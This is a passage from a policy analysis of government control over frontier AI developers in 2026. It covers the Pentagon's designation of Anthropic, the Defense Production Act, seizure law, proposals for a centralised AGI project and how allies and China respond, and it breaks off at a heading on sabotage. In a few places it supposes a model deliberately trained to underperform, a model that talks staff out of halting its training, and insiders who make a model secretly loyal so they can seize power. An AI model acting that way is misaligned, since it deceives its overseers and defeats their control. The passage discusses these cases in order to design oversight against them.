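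On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

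The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic is "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would be much broader than the two restrictions Lin described, so Michael either meant different terms or overstated them.

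### Procurement as leverage

The designation has not got the Pentagon what it wanted. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions, and Michael says the military no longer uses Claude for "war activities". A government that threatens to stop buying a product gives the seller a reason to change it, but loses both the product and that leverage once it carries out the threat.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Ending a $200 million agreement would have cost far less, so most of the pressure came from the effect on other customers, which is also where Hegseth went furthest beyond the law.

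Officials also weakened their case by making several threats at once. Lin pointed out that invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. The Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation, and the government later sought to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. A government can't easily offer to withdraw a security finding in return for better contract terms if it wants a court to accept that finding.

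If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, developers may become less open about the limits they set on their models. Anthropic told the Pentagon what it would not allow and why. A company that secretly trained its model to perform badly at the same tasks would be more dangerous to the military but less likely to be designated a supply-chain risk. The ruling could also discourage ordinary safeguards. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Under the majority's reading, a defence agency with the same problem could treat the filter that caused the refusals as evidence of a supply-chain risk.

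The dispute could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is building the system through which Anthropic would report its failures, and Hegseth belongs to the same task force. A company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon might reasonably fear that its reports would be used against it in another memo. Aviation handles this problem well by letting pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

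### Equity stakes

A government can gain influence over a company by buying part of it. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion in federal grants to Intel into a stake of just under 10%, but took no seat on the board. Two months earlier it had taken a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. The share gave the government a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad, even though it owned almost none of the company.

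The rights attached to the shares therefore matter more than their number. For closing research, a golden share with a veto over publishing weights or moving them abroad would be more useful than a passive 10% stake, and much cheaper. Anthropic went public in November at almost $2 trillion, so a 10% stake would have cost nearly $200 billion, about 22 times the price of the Intel stake.

Companies usually agree to such deals because they need money or permission. In 2008 the insurer AIG gave the government a 79.9% stake in return for an emergency loan of $85 billion. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that the government had no legal power to demand the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG's shareholders would have lost everything in bankruptcy without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the shareholders' claim because the right to sue belonged to the company. A developer in financial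 trouble may therefore have little practical protection if the government exceeds its powers.

### Should the public own AI developers?

Supporters of public ownership can argue that the public should share in the profits of a technology that may replace many workers. A public owner could also give up revenue to allow more time for safety work, which a private company under pressure from investors may not do. And if the state is going to direct a company anyway, owning it openly makes clear who is responsible, whereas under soft nationalisation officials and the company can blame each other for bad decisions.

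The first argument supports taxes or a passive public investment fund at least as well as it supports control. The second depends on what the owner wants, since a government racing China might hurry a publicly owned laboratory even more than investors would. The argument about responsibility is stronger, but it holds only if the public can find out what the laboratory does, which would be hard if the work were classified.

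A government that owns part of a developer also has a conflict of interest in regulating that developer. If it held 10% of a $2 trillion company, a safety restriction that cut the share price by 15% would lose taxpayers $30 billion on paper. Officials might then drop the restriction or impose it only on competitors. Full ownership would remove the private shareholders but not the conflict, and would give the government the models and the power to decide how to use them. People who worry about mass surveillance may prefer to leave the models with a private company that can refuse to assist with it.

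Government control of a laboratory might also destroy what the government wants from it. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who did technical work at a leading laboratory for several years, imagines how this could happen. In this scenario, the government forces a laboratory to remove a model's refusals. Staff put in less effort, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors begin to worry about political interference, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government then guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work. This slows research further, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

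jhallard calls this a thought experiment, and events have so far contradicted the financial part. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion eight months after the designation, although the shares fell back towards their offer price the next day. The part about staff remains untested because nobody has yet forced Anthropic to retrain a model. It is plausible, since experienced researchers can easily find other jobs and many have enough money to leave on principle.

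### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders, and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. A company that deliberately disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. The Act protects a company that obeys from lawsuits by other customers over the resulting delays. Congress renews most of the Act for only a few years at a time, so an official would first need to check that the relevant powers are in force.

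In March 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. The company didn't normally make ventilators, but it was already preparing to make them with a medical manufacturer, so the order didn't settle whether the government can force an unwilling company to produce something new.

The main difficulty with using the Defense Production Act to control AI models is that suppliers can refuse some orders. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may refuse an order if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item ordered. How the Act would have worked against Anthropic depends on what Hegseth ordered.

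- **The existing model on existing terms.** Anthropic would have had to supply it, ahead of other customers if necessary.
- **The existing model without the two restrictions.** Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were part of its regular terms. The Pentagon could have replied that "terms of sale" means matters such as price and delivery, not how the military uses what it buys.
- **A model retrained to refuse less.** Anthropic could have said that it sells no such product. It might also have argued that deciding what its model will say is protected speech, which courts have not settled.
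- **A model used only inside Anthropic.** The rules let suppliers refuse orders for things they make only for themselves and have never sold.

The second order would have given the government its best chance of changing anything. Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them, so the Pentagon could have used the same model without retraining it. The president's officials could rewrite the rules on refusals, but they would still have to show that the Act itself allows the order.

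### Seizure and compensation

The original Defense Production Act also let the president requisition some property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. To take over an AI developer today, a president would need another law that permits it.

The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he feared would cut off supplies for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. In a concurring opinion that became the usual guide to such disputes, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

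This limit applies even in wartime, since the United States was fighting a war in 1952. The D.C. Circuit was more deferential over AI in April, which might give a president hope that other modern judges would be too, but that court was interpreting a statute that gave the Pentagon power over its own purchases. No comparable statute lets the president seize a software company.

When Congress does authorise a seizure, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means the market price. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law. Congress then based the owners' compensation on the railways' average income over the previous three years, and the government returned the railways in 1920. That formula would work poorly for an AI developer, because most of the developer's market value comes from income that investors expect it to earn in the future.

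Even a temporary takeover could be expensive. During the Second World War, the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the company lost its customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that compensation had to cover the lost customer relationships as well as the use of the building and machines. A government that took over an AI company for two years and stopped it from serving the public could owe far more than the rent on the company's data centres.

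Model weights and secret training methods probably count as property under the Fifth Amendment, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can. The Court also held that a company can usually claim compensation afterwards but can't stop a lawful taking simply because it objects. A developer would therefore have a much better chance of blocking a seizure by showing that no law authorised it.

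A closure order that leaves the company in private hands is harder to challenge as a taking. Courts consider how much the owner loses, what it could reasonably have expected and what kind of restriction the government imposed, and they usually rule for the government. Compulsory inspections can also be challenged as takings. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had to compensate farms if it gave union organisers a right to enter them, but it also said that governments can generally make health and safety inspections a condition of a licence. A law that puts inspectors inside AI laboratories would therefore be easier to defend in court if it tied their access to a licence for dangerous work.

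Seizure also can't transfer the researchers, who can resign. If a government takes the weights, others will soon match that model, so the government will lose its advantage unless enough of the staff stay to build the next one.

### Tests of accountable control

Anyone judging a proposed control over a developer can ask five questions. The designation of Anthropic shows why each matters.

One test of a government's use of a legal power is whether the legislature authorised that use. Congress wrote § 3252 to keep saboteurs out of military systems, but Hegseth used it to announce a boycott of an American company's whole business. A broadly worded statute can pass this test and still give officials powers that legislators never meant to grant, so the law should name the kind of company and the kind of risk it covers.

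Anthropic had worked under stricter terms, with a security clearance, for more than a year before officials decided that its restrictions made it a risk. With published criteria, the company could have known in advance what would trigger the control and decided whether to bid for military work at all. Such criteria would also have made it harder for officials to add its press statements to their reasons.

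The designation took effect immediately and had no end date. A better law would make such designations expire after, say, six months unless the government renewed them with new evidence. Renewal must take real effort, because agencies have extended most patent secrecy orders year after year.

Court review may come too late to prevent damage. Anthropic waited more than five months for its first final ruling and more than six for the second. The D.C. Circuit majority also excused the Pentagon's procedural failures because, as Anthropic's petition quotes it, a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That reasoning rewards officials who have already made up their minds. The company should be able to see the evidence and respond to it before an order takes effect, except in an emergency, when a judge should review the order within days.

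Legislators also need enough information to object to a designation. Hegseth sent the required letters to congressional committees, but the letters did not say what less intrusive measures he had considered. Congress could require that explanation, along with the evidence and the expected cost, and have the designation lapse if the Pentagon did not provide all three within 30 days.

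## Putting frontier research into one closed project

A government could bring all frontier development into one programme that it runs or directs, instead of bargaining with several developers. Most proposals aim this programme at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of the proposals themselves, arguments about incentives, and the history of the Manhattan Project.

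### Who would own, build and release the models

A government would have to decide who owns the models, which staff and data centres move into the project, what private firms may still build, and who decides on deployment. It could settle these points separately. In the Manhattan Project, for example, the US government owned the factories but hired companies such as DuPont to run them.

Training is easier to centralise than release, because it takes place in a few very large data centres, while customers are everywhere. Belfield compares the arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium for ordinary power stations. The project would train a model and then either let customers use it on the project's own servers or send the weights to licensed companies, which would adapt and sell the model. Sending out the weights would give customers more choice, but it would also increase the number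 of places from which the weights could be stolen.

The best-known call for a national project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Its top recommendation in 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk. The details were less like the Manhattan Project than the name suggests. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) explains that the Commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI companies and a "DX" rating, which puts defence orders ahead of almost all others. Those measures would help companies go faster, but would not by themselves make them merge or hand over their models. A journalist objected in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that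 the Commission was calling for a race on "threadbare evidence".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be "at the helm" and the leading laboratories would have merged "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A 2026 review, *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, found growing national-security involvement but no such project. According to Futurism, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March 2026 that he had long thought a government AGI project might be better, though it didn't seem very likely.

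Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, for which allies shared the cost and got tiered access, though he admits the fighter is notorious for delays and overruns. The partnership would start with a pilot and expand with each new generation of chips, every one to two years. It would not ban private training, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and private firms would train smaller models or build on the partnership's. The US government would make the decisions, but allies and companies could withdraw if they strongly disagreed. Researchers at the nonprofit Forethought have discussed a similar coalition, modelled on the US-led satellite consortium Intelsat, that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure.

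A government could also leave the companies private and direct them as a group. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will treat developers much like defence contractors, with classified work, security clearances, compulsory reporting and government priority in a crisis. China already steers its developers through computing power, state purchases and technical standards. This is the easiest design to reach from where things stand in late 2026, but it is centralised only if the state also coordinates who trains what and when.

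| | National project | Allied partnership | Private firms under state direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the models | Government | Partnership, on agreed terms | Companies |
| Staff and data centres | Move to government sites or come under government control | Work on the largest models moves to secure US sites | Mostly stay, with secure facilities for some models |
| What private firms may do | Whatever the government licenses | Train smaller models and adapt shared ones | Train frontier models under conditions |
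| Who decides on deployment | Government | US government, after consulting its partners | Companies, unless the government objects |
| Main weakness | Few outside checks | Needs many parties to agree | Domestic competition continues |

Belfield ranks the partnership ahead of a purely national or private project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but behind a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. Allies may also remember that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, had no say in its decisions, and did not get the bomb afterwards.

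### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts to propose seven features to make a centralised AGI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

| Feature | What it adds | What it guards against | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at set intervals, after large increases in compute, and when listed abilities appear, plus a channel for dissent | Leaders learning of a danger too late | Project rules, and Congress for stronger whistleblower protection |
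| Pause protocols | Power for any technical employee to halt a training run | A model that becomes dangerous during training | Leaders' willingness to lose time |
| Board oversight | Experts who approve large training runs and risky internal uses | Managers accepting too much risk | An act of Congress |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to test the safety work and another to estimate the remaining risk | Safeguards that only appear to work | Access, expertise and independence |
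| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals and plans for crises, prepared separately from the developers | Racing against an exaggerated threat | Officials who will report unwelcome findings |
| Verification project | Ways to check whether countries are keeping an AI agreement | Having to race because nobody can trust a pause | Chipmakers and foreign governments |
| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | Research outrunning human review | A board that enforces the limits |

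To stop a training run, an employee would go to a designated colleague whose job is to carry out the order. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't talk them out of stopping the run. The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. These requirements would limit the damage a saboteur could do by pretending to be worried.

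The board would also vote at four checkpoints: before training, after the main stage of training, before internal use, and before the model gets new permissions. At each one, staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse wants these votes to require a supermajority.

She suggests borrowing appointment rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may come from one party. If an AI board of five needed a two-thirds majority to proceed, at least one of the four votes would have to come from outside the largest party. But the existing board can only make recommendations, so Congress would have to give the new one the power to say no, and might struggle to protect members who used it. In 2025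 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of other independent agencies while they challenged their removal in court.

The project's leaders could introduce or drop most of the other features without Congress. Political will matters most for pauses. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that watertight safety cases for much more advanced models may not yet be possible, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause at some point. A president who had promised to beat China would find a pause hard to accept.

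Her proposals deal mainly with the risk that a project loses control of its models or lets insiders misuse them. She includes a plan for responding to an attempted coup by people inside the project, but leaves out the wider problem of concentrated power. A board that judges only technical safety would not stop a president from using a perfectly obedient model against political opponents.

### Would one project be safer?

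Supporters expect centralisation to end the race between American companies, protect the models better and leave more time for safety work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have no American competitors, so it could apply one set of safety rules without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. This addresses the racing argument more directly than a ban on publication does. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could also slow down several separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research.

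The effect on the race with China is less clear. Suppose three equal companies pooled their chips while the compute behind leading models was doubling every six months. Tripling the compute would put the project about nine and a half months ahead of where each company would have been. But this gain comes only once, and if three equal Chinese companies did the same, the American lead would not change. The project might also lose time to bureaucracy.

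The Manhattan Project had no domestic competitor, but it still hurried. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several of its scientists later believed it had rushed because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. They had accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. The test went ahead in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May.

A single project could use the government's best security and would have fewer sites to defend. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. A single project would lower that risk, even if it attracted more attacks, as long as its own chance of a theft stayed below 49%. But a thief would get the whole country's best work at once. Forethought expects centralisation to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which would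 try harder. The government could also provide strong security to several companies.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against most of the people who would normally have overseen it than against the Soviet Union, which became the main US rival. The secrecy held against Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union had several spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. Belfield notes that the US government hid the project's funding from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. Officials did brief a few congressional leaders in 1944.

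### Concentrated power and hidden mistakes

Forethought worries that a single project would have fewer outsiders able to expose wrongdoing, less reason to sell its best models, and closer ties to the president. Insiders might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and no competing laboratory would have the expertise to notice. At the extreme, a small group could use such a model to seize power permanently. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. This would need an enormous acceleration in AI progress, and in late 2026 the leading developers are only months ahead of others.

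Aschenbrenner relies on the constitution, writing that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). The Manhattan Project only partly supports this argument. Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president in April 1945. The Interim Committee, which advised him on nuclear matters, began meeting in May, two months before the first test. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that its four scientific advisers were not full members and that nobody had to follow their advice. Other project scientists argued unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan. Congress transferred the programme to a civilian commission in 1946, after the government had made its most important decisions.

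Forethought suggests limiting a project to the main stage of training and to safety testing. The project would have to share models almost as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Customers would keep some choice, and outside experts could examine the shared models. However, these limits are policies, and a powerful project could ignore them. Competition would be a more lasting check because a competitor would still exist after the policy changed.

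Secrecy can also let mistakes last. The German physicists who wrongly rejected graphite had no outside group to correct them. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing dangerous quantities of material because secrecy had kept them from learning how uranium behaves in water. A visitor from Los Alamos happened to notice the danger. An AI project could reduce this risk by having separate teams check each other's work, but teams that use the same base model and tests may all miss the same fault.

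### The difficulties in 2026

The Manhattan Project took over a field with almost no private industry and cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Buying Anthropic alone at its November valuation would cost more than 50 times as much. Belfield adds that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main US share index, so barring them from profiting from frontier AI could damage the whole market. Futurism cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related spending accounted for about 38% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, though some economists dispute that figure.

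Contracts would avoid the purchase price, but the project would still need data centres. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a leading training run might need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and a site drawing five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Companies built their existing sites for customers as well as for research, and few if any would meet the strictest security standard. The government could build new ones, but other buyers have usually ordered the latest chips well in advance, so Belfield expects his pilot to wait for the next generation of chips. The companies would keep racing in the meantime unless the government also stopped them.

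AI companies' existing customers make centralisation harder than it was for the atomic bomb, which had no customers. Hundreds of millions of people have access to Anthropic's Fable models alone. The government could centralise only new models and leave existing ones with the companies, but the companies' products would then gradually fall behind. If the project gave the companies each new model after a year, and open-weight developers stayed four to seven months behind the frontier, customers could get something better from an open-weight model, possibly a Chinese one. To prevent this, the project would probably have to release its models to the companies before open-weight developers caught up with them.

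Staff may also refuse to move. Belfield says government security could require them to answer questions about their finances, drug use and sexual preferences, get approval for foreign travel, and work in small windowless rooms. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. The Cairo Review describes the same danger for a nationalised laboratory in China, even one with privileged access to computing power. A merger gives some protection. If three companies of equal size merged and a third of their researchers left, the project would still have twice as many researchers as any one of the companies had before.

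Excluding foreign researchers would make the shortage worse. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942. A strict citizenship rule would have kept both him and Fuchs out of the Manhattan Project.

### How to tell that a project is failing

A closed project can go wrong for years without the public noticing, so Congress should decide in advance what would count as failure and who outside the project would check for it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for internal audits. That inspector could check for failure with access to the project's models and records.

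The easiest sign to measure is the project's lead over foreign and open-weight models. If those models still caught up with the project's best as quickly as they caught up with commercial models in 2026, centralisation would not be providing the extra time that justified it. The inspector could measure the lead by giving the project's models and the others the same private tests.

Safety failures are harder to see. Passing every checkpoint on schedule would be suspicious, because safety cases are hard to make. If the project's board heard about dangerous abilities only weeks after technical staff did, reporting would have failed. For comparison, Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US system for urgent intelligence that cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. An unused dissent channel could mean that staff have no concerns or that they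 are afraid to raise them, so the inspector should also survey staff anonymously and interview those who resign.

Signs that the project has too much power include late or missing reports to Congress, growing delays before companies receive models, and the use of models for domestic political purposes. Congress should also worry if the developers start writing the estimates of China's progress, since they gain money and freedom when the threat looks worse. Congress could fund one generation of models at a time, which would fit Belfield's plan to expand in stages, and withhold the next payment until the inspector has reported.

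## How allies and rivals respond

The estimates so far assume that other governments carry on as before. But a closure may lead them to build their own models, buy from someone else, close their own research or prepare to attack. An official can allow for this by listing each important country's likely reactions, giving each reaction a rough probability and date, and re-estimating the delay and costs.

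| Reaction | Effect on the delay | Effect on the costs |
|---|---|---|
| Allies build their own models | Small at first, since training takes money and years | Duplicated spending, lost sales |
| Customers move to open-weight models | None for abilities that are already open | Lost sales, and less say over how people use AI |
| China stops publishing weights | Longer for criminals and most states | Researchers everywhere lose substitutes |
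| A rival spends more on its own research | Shorter for that rival | A closer race |
| A rival sabotages the closed project | Shorter, because the project slows down | Repairs, and a risk of war |

### Allied plans for their own AI

Customers in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning in June 2026. RUSI describes two plans announced at about that time. The European Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package, including a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure behind frontier AI. In Britain, a coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

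In June neither plan was a working alternative. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the Act, and the British coalition had announced a design effort, not a trained model. The cut-off may have strengthened the case for the Commission's package but probably did not cause it, because a package that large takes months to prepare.

Governments had already paid for some public computing. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. JUPITER, built with European and German public money, has about 24,000 similar chips. Both opened in 2025. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, Isambard-AI would need about 27 days to do 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. JUPITER could do ten times as many in about two months. But scientists in many fields share these machines, so a national AI project could not have either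 to itself for long.

*Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (University of Surrey, 2026) summarises an August white paper by two of the university's researchers, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, on Britain's dependence on foreign models, especially in critical infrastructure. They think Britain can't compete directly with the United States and China, so it should concentrate on running frontier AI locally, where no foreign government can switch it off. They also want the government to record loss of access as a national risk, address it in procurement terms, and negotiate guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

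The June cut-off supports the advice about contracts. RUSI notes that Microsoft had promised European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services. A lawsuit would have come too late for Anthropic's customers, who lost access within hours. A guarantee between governments could also fail, but Washington would at least have to break a promise to an ally.

For now, running models locally mostly means using open-weight ones, which Woodward and Rogoyski warn are an imperfect fallback. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of models and their backup.

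The situation has been compared to satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States would deny others the GPS signal was enough to make Europe fund its own system, Galileo, and China build BeiDou. The comparison probably understates the cost of independence in AI. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, but a model falls behind within months, so an ally would have to keep paying for new training runs.

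The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the attack campaigns documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services that organisations had left exposed to the internet. They conclude that a pound spent fixing such weaknesses currently protects infrastructure better than a pound spent training an advanced model. An ally that followed this advice would react to a closure much less dramatically than the June announcements suggest.

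### The move to open-weight models

Countries that can't afford to build a frontier model can adapt someone else's. RUSI lists regional and national projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Sarvam in India. It expects American restrictions to push more countries towards open-weight models. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

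The Cairo Review similarly argues that whenever Washington gains more control over model releases, open models that it can't withdraw, particularly Chinese ones, become more attractive.

The best adoption data come from Hugging Face. RUSI reports that Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the platform. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found in 2025 that Chinese developers' share of downloads of new open models had reached about 17% over a year, compared with just under 16% for American developers.

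These figures show that Chinese open models were already popular before the June cut-off, so they can't show how many customers left because of it. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank that downloads a large model once may use it for millions of requests. To measure the effect of a closure, an official would need to compare how each affected country's downloads and paid use of hosted models changed after the closure with the change in a country it didn't affect.

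The United States loses more than sales. Once a foreign hospital or ministry runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, American companies can't monitor the model for misuse, and American officials have less to withhold in future. The hospital or ministry also depends on the developer for the next version, which China may decide to restrict.

### China's own restrictions

China has placed firmer restrictions on people than on AI models. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that leading AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek began facing limits on foreign travel earlier in 2026. By September, the government had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. Separate rules in force since 15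 September let officials stop people from leaving the country over possible violations of industrial or technological security.

These restrictions keep unwritten knowledge in China, but may drive away people who have not yet acquired it. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying home and going abroad. If the most talented leave, China will lose researchers it could otherwise have kept.

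Beijing has also blocked the sale of companies. It ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, and moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. According to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relays a Reuters report, officials investigated Manus and several other start-ups for possible breaches of export controls. In June China tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, data or technology.

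The Chinese government can also influence developers without owning them. The Cairo Review mentions cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models and informal guidance. It argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington, but can't order a laboratory to stay at the frontier.

Models themselves remain less restricted. In the weeks before 8 July, China's commerce ministry discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Outlook India reports that the limits could cover open-weight models, closed models and models not yet released. Officials had not decided whether or when to impose them.

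Chinese developers kept publishing some of their best weights after those talks. Z.AI, which took part, had released GLM-5.3 by October. Alibaba, however, kept at least one of its November models closed. That is weak evidence of a government order, because Alibaba also earns money by selling access to its models. Beijing also has a reason to hesitate, since, as Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* points out, a restriction could undermine Beijing's offer of open models as a development tool for lower-income countries.

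American closure explains only part of this, since Bloomberg first reported the travel limits in May, before the cut-off. But Outlook India reports that Chinese officials feared the United States could use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software, and that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called for a Chinese equivalent. The fear was reasonable, given that the Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA was already using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

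The earlier illustrations can show how much a Chinese decision to stop publishing weights would matter. In them, a well-funded rival outside China waited an average of 3.4 months for a withheld capability, or 8 months if no open-weight substitute existed. Restrictions on American open models put 50 to 75 research papers a year at risk if researchers could use Chinese models instead, and 200 to 300 if they couldn't. Suppose an official sees a 30% chance both that an American closure would lead Beijing to end open releases and that nobody else would fill the gap. The expected delay then rises to 4.8 months, and the expected number of papers at risk rises to between 95 and 143 a year.

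So this reaction makes the closure better at delaying outsiders and worse for research. It doesn't delay Chinese developers any further, since they could presumably still use Chinese models. If they also reacted by investing more and cut their average time to develop the capability themselves from 12 months to 8, their overall wait would fall from 3.4 months to 3.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

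Some rivals may treat a closed national project as a military threat. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) are also reasons not to race.

1. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.
2. If governments are rational and understand this, a rival will see that losing the race could end its independence.
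3. It may therefore attack before the leader finishes, or cut its own safety work to catch up.
4. Even the winner might lose control of the system, or end up with a government too powerful for its own citizens to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

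Suppose a government values restraint by both sides at 10, racing alone at 7, racing against a rival at 4, and holding back while the rival races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 57% likely to do the same. Inspections that raise its confidence from 40% to 70% would change its decision. But if it valued racing alone at 12, it would race however much it trusted the rival, and better inspections wouldn't help.

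One reply is that some leaders value winning alone more than mutual restraint, perhaps because they expect to control the system safely. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Another reply is that inspectors can count large data centres but may miss better training methods, so neither side could be confident enough that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic that countries could verify an agreement.

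A sceptic can also reject the first step of Katzke and Futerman's argument, that AI could bring a decisive military advantage. If AI instead brings a series of modest advantages, a rival has much less reason to start a war over it. That removes most of the danger in their argument, but also the main reason for an emergency national project. An official can't consistently use the prospect of a decisive advantage to justify closure and then ignore it when estimating how China will react.

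Rivals may also distrust genuine safety measures. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for too often merging the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States must stay ahead of China. Merging them gives Chinese officials reason to see safety standards as a way to exclude China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

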